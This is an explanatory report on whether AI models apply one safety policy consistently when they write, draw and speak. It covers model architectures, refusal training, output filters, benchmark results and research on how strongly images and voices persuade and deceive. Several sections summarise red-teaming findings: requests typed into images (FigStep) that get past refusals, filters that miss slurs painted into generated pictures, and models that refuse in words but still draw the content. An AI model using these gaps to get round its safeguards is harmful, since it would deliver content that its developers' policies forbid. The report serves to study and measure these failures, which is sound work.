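# Consistency of safety policy across the text, image and audio outputs of one model

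## Models that write, draw and speak, and how they learn to refuse

Some AI models can answer in more than one medium. If a user asks how a volcano erupts, such a model may write a paragraph, make a drawing or speak an explanation. The medium of the answer is its output form, or "output modality" in technical papers. The model's developer also has a safety policy, a set of rules on what the model may produce. These rules typically prohibit things like help with weapons or sexual images of minors. A safety policy is consistent across outputs if its rules hold equally when the model writes, draws and speaks.

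Models often don't apply the same safety policy to every kind of output. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that, for nearly all of them, requests for pictures led to unsafe results more often than requests for text. This is partly because of how engineers build these models, since "one model" can refer to several quite different designs.

### Tokens, language models and backbones

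A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary; Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, put the vocabulary of their Qwen3.5 models at 250,000. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of these single steps:

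p(x₁, …, x_N) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour, until this formula assigns real text a high probability. Generating one piece at a time in this way is called "autoregressive" generation. The formula also works when the pieces stand for patches of a picture or fractions of a second of sound.

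Developers usually start with an existing language model, the backbone, and train it further on images or audio. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, define "unification" as this learning process, which turns an initial model, usually a language model, into one that both understands and generates. The result is a unified model, called "any-to-any" if it can both take in and produce text, images and audio.

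The Qwen Team reports that it first locked the parameters of the backbone language model and trained only the parts that convert images and sound into something it can process. The team then unlocked everything and trained on about 4 trillion tokens, of which 0.92 trillion were text. The backbone's learned behavior, including refusal, is stored in its parameters, so training that changes them can overwrite it.

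### Three ways to make a picture

The first way treats a picture as a kind of text. *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. Engineers train an encoder to compress each picture into a sequence of codes from a limited codebook, and a decoder to rebuild the picture from those codes. The language model predicts the codes, now called image tokens, one by one, as it predicts words, and the decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. Emu3 and Janus-Pro, two open models that recur in the safety literature, work this way. Janus-Pro has separate encoding paths for the pictures it reads and the pictures it draws, which Peng and colleagues explain as a way to reduce conflict between the two tasks.

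Diffusion is the second way, and it has for years been the standard one for models that only generate images. During training, the software takes a real picture and adds random noise in many small steps until only noise remains. At step t it samples the new version x_t from a normal distribution with mean √(1−β_t) · x_t₋₁ and variance β_t, a small number that the developer sets. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared error. To generate a picture, the model reverses the process, starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's prompt. The whole picture sharpens at once instead of growing piece by piece. A few unified models also generate text by repeated refinement, and *DiFuse* (2026) places MMaDA and UniDisc in this group.

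Hybrids combine the two, with a language model writing text token by token and diffusion producing the picture. BAGEL and Show-o2 are the hybrids that safety researchers test most. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) separates "deep" from "shallow" fusion by how closely the two parts are joined. In deep fusion, which BAGEL uses, a single transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, processes both text and image. Even so, BAGEL has separate sets of parameters for understanding and generating, which exchange information only in the network's attention step, according to *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (2026). In shallow fusion, which OmniGen2 uses, a model that reads text and images processes the prompt, a small adapter converts its internal vectors, and a separate diffusion network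 generates the image from the converted vectors. *Argus-Unified* (2026) describes some designs of this sort as loosely coupled rather than fully unified.

Papers differ in how they classify these models. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) lists BAGEL as a diffusion model, while most others call it a hybrid. It is safer to compare models by how much their text and image generation share. In a loosely coupled model, the network that generates images receives vectors and returns only pixels, so a refusal in words has to come from another component.

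### Two ways to speak

The older method for speech is a pipeline. One program transcribes what the user says, a language model writes a reply, and a speech generator reads the reply out. Because the language model writes the words, its refusals carry over to speech. According to *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the transcript loses the speaker's tone, the three stages add delay, and errors in one stage feed into the next.

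A model that uses speech tokens avoids the chain. A tokenizer cuts the sound wave into short segments and gives each a code, a language model predicts the next codes, and a vocoder turns them back into sound. A single speech token may not mean anything at the level of words. This differs from text because the model can in principle go straight from the user's voice to its own without writing a sentence that anyone could inspect.

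Qwen's Omni models sit somewhere in between. They have two parts, a "Thinker" that writes text and a "Talker" that produces speech tokens. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) introduced this design. The Talker receives the Thinker's text as it is written, together with internal representations of the conversation, and a small network immediately converts the Talker's speech tokens into sound. The user therefore hears the start of a reply before the Thinker has finished writing it. For the smaller version of Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team calculate a delay of 235 milliseconds between a spoken question and the first sound of the answer.

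The link between the Thinker and the Talker has changed from version to version. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a version in which the Talker no longer receives the Thinker's internal text representations, which let the developers give each part its own standing instructions. Qwen3.5-Omni, the latest version, interleaves text and speech tokens in one stream. Its Talker also varies loudness, rhythm and emotion with the context, so the words of a reply do not fully determine how it sounds. *XBot-Omni* (2026), a model for robots, reuses the Talker of Qwen3.5-Omni.

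### Refusal training and filters

After its initial training, a language model will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. Developers change this in two steps. First, they train the model on supervised examples that pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token. Second, they use preference training or reinforcement learning. In preference training, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labelled, and adjusts the parameters to make it more probable relative to the worse. Reinforcement learning instead uses a numerical score for each answer the model generates. If the training works, the result is a model-level refusal, in which the model itself generates the words that decline the request.

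Most of this work has used text, partly because a model can turn a text answer into a refusal at any token, while no picture obviously means "no". The backbones also began as text models, so the examples and human ratings were in text too. Finally, image generation developed as a separate field, as Zhao and colleagues recount, using diffusion models while the language field used autoregressive ones.

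The Qwen Team's training recipe fits this pattern. To improve answers to spoken questions, the team trained the model to match its own answers to the same questions in text. This step concerns the form of the input, but it shows that text is the reference. The Thinker's final stage rewards stable behaviour in long conversations, such as staying in one language and keeping a consistent persona. The Talker also learns from human preferences, and then from recordings of particular speakers. None of the stages listed for either component is specifically about refusing. Presumably the team expect the Talker's speech to be safe as long as the Thinker's words are safe.

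Some safety training does target forms other than text. In 2024 OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice, to refuse to identify people from their voices, a risk that hardly exists in text.

Filters, the other line of defence, are separate programs around the model. An input filter checks the request before the model runs, and an output filter checks the result before the user gets it. A block by either filter is a system-level refusal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a stack of these filters (a system card is a developer's public safety document for a release). A language model first checks the request against the policy. A second model, which can read both text and images, then checks everything that goes into the image generator and the picture that comes out. OpenAI tested the stack with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst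 model, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user an unsafe picture. Ordinary users send far fewer such prompts, so the last figure is a poor guide to how often unsafe pictures appear in everyday use.

An output filter has less time to check speech than images. It can check a whole image before the user sees it, but a listener hears the first words of a spoken reply before the model has generated the rest.

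### Unsafe rate, refusal rate and over-refusal

Suppose a tester has 200 harmful requests and sends each one twice, once asking for text and once for a picture of the same content. These are matched requests, since only the output form differs. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

| | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or blocked | 150 | 40 |
| Answered with harmless content | 40 | 100 |
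| Answered with unsafe content | 10 | 60 |
| **Refusal rate** | 75% | 20% |
| **Unsafe rate** | 5% | 30% |

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines or a filter blocks. The unsafe rate, which papers often call "attack success rate", is the share that leads to content that breaks the policy. Another AI model, the judge model, usually classifies which answers break it. The output gap is the difference between the two forms of output, here 25 percentage points in the unsafe rate.

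The two rates do not add up to 100%, and the middle row is hard to interpret. Some of those 100 harmless pictures may come from a model that steered away from the harmful part of the request, and others from a model that could not draw what the user wanted. An image generator can therefore look safe only because it is weak. Lee and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in their own risk scores, which do not distinguish good safety training from a failure to follow instructions.

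A model that refused every request would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless, so over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests, needs a separate test. If a model refuses 8 of 100 harmless requests, its over-refusal rate is 8%. Many safety benchmarks don't measure this. Peng and colleagues treat it as outside the scope of their benchmark and measure the models' general ability instead. This catches a model that refuses indiscriminately, but probably not one that is a little too cautious about sensitive topics.

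### One product, several models

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page suggests that ChatGPT uses different models to write, draw and speak, since it has separate system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.6, the voice model GPT-Live-1.1 and the GPT-6 models. A user could easily take them for one model because they share an application. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026) put the company's output at 4 billion images a week.

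OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. The later card for Images 2.5 instead describes requests going to a separately named image generation model, and does not describe that model's architecture. Outsiders cannot tell how much, if anything, it shares with the model that writes the text.

HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that ChatGPT's voice feature began as three chained models, became a single model, and in 2026 moved to GPT-Live, which can listen and talk at once. GPT-Live also passes harder work to other models. OpenAI notes in its system card that this work reflects the safety training of the model that did it. A single spoken answer can therefore depend on the safety training of two models.

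Google's range is similarly divided. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page presents image models "built on Gemini" and lists Gemini, Gemini Omni and Gemini Audio as separate entries. The newest speech models are Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate (GadgetBond, *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, 3 December 2026). Google intends Gemini Omni to handle any-to-any generation, but started with video and promised image and audio output only "in time" (*Introducing Gemini Omni*). Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* page lists text and video as outputs and images only as an input. Qwen3.5-Omni produces text and speech but not images.

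A chat application may send image requests to a separate model without the user knowing. If ChatGPT refuses to describe a scene but then draws it, the cause could be one model with inconsistent norms or two models with different training. A tester who sees only the outputs can't tell which. With open models such as BAGEL or Janus-Pro, researchers can inspect the model and check which parameters produced each output.

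## What it means for one policy to hold across words, pictures and speech

A safety policy can be consistent in at least three senses. The developer may apply one written rule to every output form. The model may either grant every request in a matched set or refuse them all. Or the expected harm may be equal whichever form the user asks for. A model can easily be consistent in one sense and not in another.

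### Rules, verdicts and outcomes

Suppose a developer's only rule about violence is that the model must not explain how to commit it. The model can then consistently draw a rifle and refuse to write a recipe for explosives, because only the recipe explains how to commit violence.

One rule can also allow words in one medium and forbid the same words in another. For example, a rule might forbid anything that people could mistake for a genuine statement by a real politician. A model could follow it by writing a parody speech with a clear label at the top but declining to read the speech in the politician's voice, because a recording easily loses its label.

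Different rules can produce the same verdict. Lee and colleagues wrote separate rules for pictures and text for their benchmark, but a fake letter from a bank breaks the forgery rule in both sets. The picture rule covers counterfeit documents such as diplomas and passports, and the text rule covers writing that imitates official formatting to pass as genuine.

Outcomes need a little arithmetic. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time, and a verdict is really a rate. Let p(c, f) be the probability that the model delivers harmful content c in form f when a user asks for it, and h(c, f) the harm that the content does once delivered. The expected harm of a request is then

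H(c, f) = p(c, f) · h(c, f)

Verdicts are equal when the probability of delivery, p, is the same in every form, and outcomes are equal when the expected harm is the same, which is p times the harm done by delivered content, h. Suppose a picture does three times the harm of a paragraph on the same subject (an invented figure), and the model delivers each 5% of the time. The verdicts are equal, but the expected harm from pictures is three times as high. Delivering the paragraph 15% of the time would equalize the harm, but no developer would want that. Whenever h differs between forms, the only way to equalize both verdicts and outcomes is to refuse every time in every form.

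A model can also make different decisions about the same request in two media and still produce the same outcome. It might refuse to write out a dangerous procedure but agree to draw it, and neither response would do any harm if the diagram were too garbled to follow.

Benchmarks mostly measure verdicts, since h depends on what people do with the content. Even a verdict can be ambiguous, because a unified model may refuse in words and then draw the picture anyway. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) scores such responses in two ways, though it tests impossible requests rather than harmful ones. Its strict score counts a refusal only if the response ends without an image, while its lenient score also counts a refusal followed by an image. Only the strict score makes sense for harmful requests, because the lenient one credits a model that still gives the user the picture.

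### Why verdicts differ

If a model refuses to write something and then draws it, there are four possible explanations. The developer may have chosen different rules for text and images. The rule may be the same but enforced less strictly for images. The model may be unable to produce the content in one of the forms, which makes that form look safe. Or the tester may have treated the forms differently.

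Some policies deliberately set different rules for text and images. In 2025, when ChatGPT began generating images through GPT-4o, OpenAI's head of model behavior called images "visceral" in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* and described rules made for the launch, including an opt-out list for public figures who didn't want the model to depict them. An equivalent list for people who don't want the model to write about them is hard to imagine. Lee and colleagues wrote text and image rules that differ less. Their rules on hate, gore and step-by-step instructions are nearly identical. On ordinary violence, the image rule is stricter because it prohibits showing an assault or someone brandishing a weapon even without blood, while the text rules target threats, incitement and gory description. The image rule might therefore prohibit an illustration of a fistfight that the text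 rules would allow in a novel.

Lee and colleagues found more unsafe results when they asked for pictures than when they asked for text. Deliberate strictness about pictures can't explain this difference, because a stricter rule for pictures should make a model draw less than it writes.

Weak enforcement is a better candidate. Lee and colleagues note that commercial policies for image generation restrict hateful imagery. *AnimalFarm* (2026) nevertheless got hateful pictures of humanlike animal characters from 88.3% of its 14,250 requests to current image models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, but it still produced a picture for 66.6% of the text-only requests, and every one of those pictures was hateful. The study shows poor enforcement for pictures, but it doesn't compare them with text outputs, so it can't measure a gap between the two.

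A model can have a low unsafe rate because it is unable to carry out harmful requests, and this is easy to overlook. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Show-o, an early open unified model, produced unsafe pictures for 60.6% of text prompts. When the harmful request appeared as words inside an image and the model had to answer in text, its unsafe rate was 0.0%. But its average severity score was 1.00, on a scale where a refusal counts as 0 and a harmless answer as 1, so it almost never refused. It was probably too weak to read the request and act on it. Across four models, the unsafe rate for text rose with the score on MMMU, a test of difficult questions about images, with a correlation of 0.96. Four models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the trend is consistent with this explanation. A tester can check for inability by asking for something harmless of similar difficulty, such as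 a diagram of how to assemble a bookshelf.

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues shares targets among tasks with the same output form, but not between pictures and text. It has 781 targets for pictures and 1,226 for text, made in different ways. A picture target describes a scene that includes the forbidden element. A text target is an innocent-sounding instruction, such as to translate or summarize something, that leads to harmful text if the model follows it. The two sets are not matched requests and could differ in difficulty. The results for "Gemini-2.5" also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text. The difference between pictures and text appears in nearly every model they tested, so it is hard to dismiss, but its size is uncertain.

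Judging the outputs can add to the problem, because evaluators may agree more about one format than another. Peng and colleagues report that in one setting, evaluators agreed on 95.7% of BAGEL's text answers but only 83.6% of its edited pictures. For another model, Tar-7B, they agreed more often about the pictures, so text isn't always easier to judge.

### One hateful sentence, written, drawn and spoken

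Suppose a user asks a model to write a sentence full of slurs, then to draw a man holding a sign with that sentence on it, and then to say it aloud. Different verdicts on the three requests are hardest to defend in this case, because the words are identical and the justification has to come from something other than wording.

The scene around a sign can change what the words mean. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, give the example of "yellow fever", which is a disease on a hospital wall but may be a sexual remark next to people of a certain ethnicity. A realistic picture also looks like evidence that somebody held the sign. Speech adds a tone of voice, and a clip can circulate without the earlier sentence explaining that it was a quotation. All of these are reasons to be stricter about the sign and the recording than about the typed sentence. A history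 teacher may have a good reason to want the sign, but the same reason would justify typing the sentence in a worksheet. It is hard to think of a rule that would forbid typing the words but allow them on a sign in a picture.

So if a model does that, weak enforcement is the likely explanation, and Kumar and colleagues show how it can happen. They had five image generators put offensive words into pictures. A text classifier flagged all of the words when it read them in the prompts. They then ran filters on the finished pictures:

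| Image generator | Filter for unsafe scenes | Stable Diffusion's safety filter | Reading the words, then classifying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.24% | 46.45% | 90.83% |
| SD3 | 13.95% | 33.18% | 76.43% |
| Infinity | 9.67% | 31.23% | 64.78% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.40% | 34.32% | 60.64% |
| SDXL | 6.63% | 27.45% | 49.66% |

The first two filters check for things like nudity and violence, and they miss most of the slurs. Software that reads the lettering does much better, but small spelling mistakes cause it to miss insults that a person would still recognize. The differences in the last column therefore partly reflect how well each model spells. FLUX spells best of the five, so its slurs are easier both to read and to detect.

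Training the generator to avoid the words is not straightforward either. When Kumar and colleagues tried Safe-CLIP, a method that steers image generators away from unsafe content, it garbled harmless words almost as much as offensive ones (their measure of spelling changes rose by 2.75 and 2.77, respectively). None of the five models is a unified model, so the results don't show whether a model that refuses to type a slur would draw it. They do show that a developer could enforce the same rule about slurs well in text and hardly at all on signs in generated images.

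With speech, a filter can read the slur before anyone hears it, provided that the model writes its reply out before speaking.

### A wound and a dangerous procedure

Different verdicts for text and images are much easier to justify when the subject is a graphic injury. The rules that Lee and colleagues wrote are almost the same for both forms. They prohibit vivid, gory detail for shock value but leave room for medical and educational uses. A writer can say that a soldier lost his leg without describing the wound, but an illustrator who draws the moment has to decide how much of the wound to show, and a realistic image generator will tend to fill in details that the prompt leaves out. The same rule can therefore permit a sentence about the injury but forbid a picture of it.

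It is also unclear what would count as a matched request. A sentence contains far less detail than a picture, but a page of close description may contain more of the kind that upsets people. A tester who compares a one-line description with a photorealistic image will find a difference that has little to do with the model's norms. It would be more informative if a model declined to describe a wound at length but drew it in full, because a stricter rule for pictures couldn't explain that result. The cause would probably be weak enforcement.

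For a dangerous procedure, such as synthesizing a poison, the written rules for text and images hardly differ. Lee and colleagues prohibit step-by-step instructions, sources of supplies and component specifications in both. There is no obvious reason to treat a usable diagram more leniently than usable prose. Most of the doubt is about what counts as usable. A picture of a smoking flask looks dangerous but contains no procedure, and a neat flowchart with the wrong quantities may be worthless. A judge model that goes by appearances would mark both as unsafe and overstate the gap between text and images, while one that can't read small labels would wrongly pass a usable diagram.

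A model's inability matters more here than in the other two cases, because a procedure is useful only if every step is right. A model that draws nonsensical diagrams does little harm by agreeing to draw them, but a developer who relies on that inability has no protection once the next version draws better.

### When the form of the request changes instead

All these cases vary the form of the answer. An input gap is instead a difference in safety that depends on whether the request arrives as text, image or audio. The two are easy to confuse, and some benchmarks vary both at once. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, image editing starts from a picture and an instruction, while the text task starts from text alone. Isolating the effect of the output form requires comparing tasks with the same kind of input, such as text-to-image with text-to-text, or image editing with answering questions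 about an image.

Researchers have studied the input gap for longer. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 images that they classed as toxic and had a model write a caption for each. They then gave three models either the image or the caption and asked for a description of the toxic content. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 86.90% of the captions about guns but only 5.72% of the gun images, and 5.72% was the highest rate that any of the three models reached on any category of image. However, the categories included alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and few policies would require a model to refuse to describe a bottle of beer.

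Xu and colleagues traced the failure to the network layers where words like "sorry" suddenly become more likely after a toxic caption. At those layers, the models' internal representation of an image had diverged from that of a caption with the same meaning, so the image didn't trigger a refusal. Later work suggests that text safety training still partly carries over to other media. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) took the direction in a model's internal activations that separates refused from accepted text requests, and found that strengthening it also makes models safer with images and video. The effect varied between models and layers, and without a correction it made models refuse harmless inputs.

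The gap was still there in November 2026. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested three models that reason about images before they answer. They used FigStep, a set of harmful instructions that a tester can type or show as an image of the words. They also gave each model a short warning that the request was harmful and should be refused.

| Model | Unsafe rate, typed request | Unsafe rate, request as an image |
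|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

Without the warning, LLaVA-CoT's rates were 55.6% and 70.1%, so the warning eliminated unsafe answers to typed requests but reduced them much less for images. Part of LLaVA-CoT's gap may come from the set-up, because without an image the model doesn't use its multimodal thinking mode. Yousaf and colleagues also tried five more elaborate warnings on LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision, including one that told the model to treat any words in an image as if the user had typed them. Even the best of the five left unsafe rates of 25.2% and 22.9%.

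The models in these input studies all answered in text, so the results can't show whether a model will draw or say what it refuses to write.

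## Whether words, pictures and voices should follow different rules

A developer could apply the same rules to all of a model's outputs or write separate ones for text, images and speech. Supporters of separate rules argue that pictures and voices affect people more strongly than words, that people take them as evidence that something happened, and that they can copy a real person's face or voice. They also argue that words carry instructions more precisely, and that a picture can't qualify its own content as a description can. Most of these arguments favor stricter rules for pictures and speech, but the one about instructions favors a stricter rule for text.

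### Emotional and persuasive force

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested whether video persuades people more than text does. They used 7,609 Americans and 72 short clips, of which 48 were political advertisements and 24 were about COVID-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned a participant to watch it, to read a detailed transcript that also described the visuals, or to see nothing. People who had watched or read then rated whether the event had really taken place, for example whether Senator Bernie Sanders had called for free public college. Everyone rated how far they agreed with the message.

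Compared with the transcript, video raised belief in the event by 0.26 standard deviations (SD) for the advertisements and 0.28 SD for the COVID-19 clips, but it raised agreement by only 0.08 and 0.11 SD. A shift of 0.1 SD would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The transcript had raised agreement by 0.07 and 0.14 SD over seeing nothing, so pictures and sound roughly doubled a small effect. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that even this may overstate video's advantage, because a real article is probably more persuasive than a transcript.

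In *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on foreign policy attitudes, an AI-generated video shifted feelings and policy preferences about as much as a long text alone and slightly less than a long text with AI images. All three had more effect than a short text, which suggests that the amount of detail matters more than the medium.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) seems to be a counterexample. In three experiments with 2,580 participants, AI images of disasters such as flooded cities made people more fearful, sad and guilty than text alone, and photo-like images did this more than schematic ones. But the text-only group read a simple call for climate action, so the images probably added information about the disaster as well as changing the medium. The stronger feelings also didn't make people more willing to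 accept sacrifices such as higher fuel taxes. In the first experiment, average willingness was 4.5 with the photo-like image and 4.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Viewers also felt pressured by the realistic images, and those who suspected that an unlabelled image was AI-generated were less willing to accept sacrifices than people who had seen only text.

Pictures generated to match a written argument may still make it more persuasive, though the effect varied across the five controversial topics that Quadras, Stede and Wachsmuth (2026) tested in *Assessing the Persuasive Effect of AI-Generated Image Support of Arguments*. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that a single open text conversation with an AI shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD. That is more than three times what video added in the experiments by Wittenberg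 and colleagues. The issues and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but a developer concerned about persuasion should probably worry about long text conversations before pictures.

This doesn't remove the case for rules about gore, which exist to prevent distress rather than changes of opinion. None of these experiments compared a spoken message with the same words in writing, so the claim is mostly an assumption for voices.

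### Pictures and recordings as evidence

A photograph normally requires that something was in front of the camera. This direct relationship between picture and scene is called "indexicality", and an AI image can look like a photograph without having it. If a stranger writes that there has been an explosion near the Pentagon, readers have only the stranger's word, whereas a fake photograph looks like direct evidence of the explosion. *What you see is not what you get anymore* describes one such image, which spread through verified social media accounts and briefly moved financial markets.

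Wittenberg and colleagues' results on belief support this claim much better than their results on agreement support the claim about persuasion. However, their clips were real, and a fabricated clip may have flaws that give it away. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people tell real political speeches from fabricated ones in five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants. In one, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump, knowing that half were fake. In another, 200 people simply described what came to mind, and the researchers counted how often they voiced suspicion.

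| Form of the speech | Correct when told to look for fakes | Fake speeches that raised suspicion unprompted | Real speeches that raised suspicion unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Audio | 81% | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 32.4% | 6% |

People did worst with text in both experiments. With only a transcript, they did little better than guessing, because they had to judge by whether the words sounded like something the politician would say. Anyone who wants stricter rules for pictures because pictures deceive has to explain why text, the form people are worst at checking, should have laxer rules.

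The advantage of video depends on flaws in the fakes. When Groh and colleagues replaced voice actors with text-to-speech software, the share of fake videos that people identified fell from 83% to 72%. These fakes used 2023 tools, and newer fakes probably contain fewer clues. The speakers were also two of the most familiar men in the world, which must have helped people spot the fakes. When viewers had not been asked about fakes, about two thirds of the fake videos raised no suspicion.

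Other experiments give mixed results. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false news as text, with AI-generated images or with real video taken out of context. According to reader's notes on the study, one false story was about a missile strike on flight MH370, which disappeared, and the other was about a peace deal between Putin and Zelenskyy. The three forms were equally credible for the MH370 story. For the story about the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the real video was more credible than the text or the AI-generated images.

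Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did. They found no consistent evidence that deepfakes are uniquely convincing, but many of the experiments didn't compare them with text or another format. Research on memory has the same gap. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), which had no text condition, found that people who had seen AI-edited versions of photographs later reported 3.8 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 2.3 for people who had seen unedited photographs and 4.6 for people who had seen AI videos made from the edited ones. Ching and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctored photographs produced no more false memories than written stories did.

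Pictures may also be losing their standing as evidence. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 participants judged political images from social media, half of them AI-generated, and labelled 58.83% as AI. They recognized only 64.14% of the authentic photographs as authentic. Real photographs lose credibility as people grow more suspicious, and every convincing fake adds to the problem, so I'd be wary of concluding that strict picture rules are pointless because fakes will soon deceive nobody.

 

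The claim therefore holds best for realistic video and recordings, less well for still images, and hardly at all for cartoons or diagrams. It supports a stricter rule for anything that could pass as a record of a real event, but not for pictures in general.

### A real person's face and voice

Pictures and recordings can reproduce a person's own face or voice, which text cannot do. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the audio with a voice-cloning service earned $150. The consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges.

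Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 ordinary speakers with the same service and recruited 604 listeners. Some listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The typical listener answered "same person" 83.3% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, and 11.1% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. Other listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners were more accurate with longer ones.

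Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also found that clones can sound as real as human voices. Listeners rated AI voices as more dominant than human ones, and some as more trustworthy. A cloned voice can thus give a false identity and some unearned authority to words that would be unremarkable in an email.

One objection to separate rules is that text can also wrong a real person. Someone can forge a letter in a colleague's name or write a sexual story about her. If the wrong is impersonation or humiliation without consent, one rule could prohibit it in every medium. The charges over the Biden call included voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, offenses a person could also commit in writing.

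But the objection doesn't cover harm that occurs when nobody is deceived. A pornographic deepfake can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake, as Ching and colleagues note. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake damaged opinions of the politician it showed even though viewers rated its credibility low. A sexual story can also humiliate someone, but a deepfake shows the victim's own face. Similarly, a cloned voice uses a real person's voice even if it only reads out a weather forecast. A rule about consent to the use of a face or voice has no close equivalent for ordinary text. Of the five claims, this one gives the clearest reason for separate rules.

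### Instructions

Text can give the substances, quantities and order of steps for a dangerous procedure in a few lines, while most pictures of dangerous things show no procedure. This is a reason to be stricter about text. Even within text, OpenAI distinguishes discussion from instructions. Its principle is that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion", but the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb.

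An image generator that spells well can draw a page of instructions, and a voice model can read the same page aloud. Pictures are also more precise than text for some information. A wiring diagram shows which parts connect more clearly than a paragraph does, and a floor plan shows a building's layout more clearly than written directions. This supports a strict rule for precise instructions in any form, though a developer may reasonably put more effort into enforcing it on text as long as models write usable procedures more reliably than they draw them.

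### Hedging and framing

A writer can report that a minister denies taking a bribe, but an illustrator who draws him with the bribe has shown him taking it, because a drawing has no equivalent of the word "not". Drawing him refusing the bribe would show a different event. A writer can also leave details open. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)* notes, in discussing experiments on moral judgment, that readers have to "fill in the blanks" of a text, whereas a picture or video supplies concrete details. Speech is closer to text in this respect, since a speaker can say "allegedly".

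When a picture can't include a caveat, the application can add one beside it as a caption or label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how well this works for video. They made a deepfake in which a fictional official admits to taking a bribe, and asked viewers to rate his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group, which saw a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, gave an average rating of −0.29.

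The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence. Some viewers who believed the warning still relied on the confession. Because the official was fictional, participants may have treated the video as part of the story rather than as a fake to disregard, as Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. They also didn't test a written confession with the same warning, and people might be just as bad at disregarding one. According to the notes on the study by Hameleers and van der Meer, fact-checks reduced the credibility of text, AI images and video by about the same amount.

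There is little evidence that viewers resist labels on pictures more than labels on text. However, a picture is easily separated from its label, while removing "allegedly" from a sentence requires a deliberate edit. Whole paragraphs of framing are easier to lose than a single word, and a dishonest quotation can remove context from a text, as cropping can from a picture.

### The case for one rule

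The alternative is to base rules on the harmful purpose that content serves. A forged bank letter, a scam phone call and a counterfeit ID all serve fraud, so a developer who prohibits help with fraud doesn't need a separate reason to prohibit each. A rule about purpose is easier to explain to users, and it also covers output forms that the developer hasn't added yet. But a request rarely reveals its purpose, and the form of output requested is sometimes the best clue available. A photorealistic image of a named politician in handcuffs may have innocent uses, but far fewer than a paragraph imagining the arrest.

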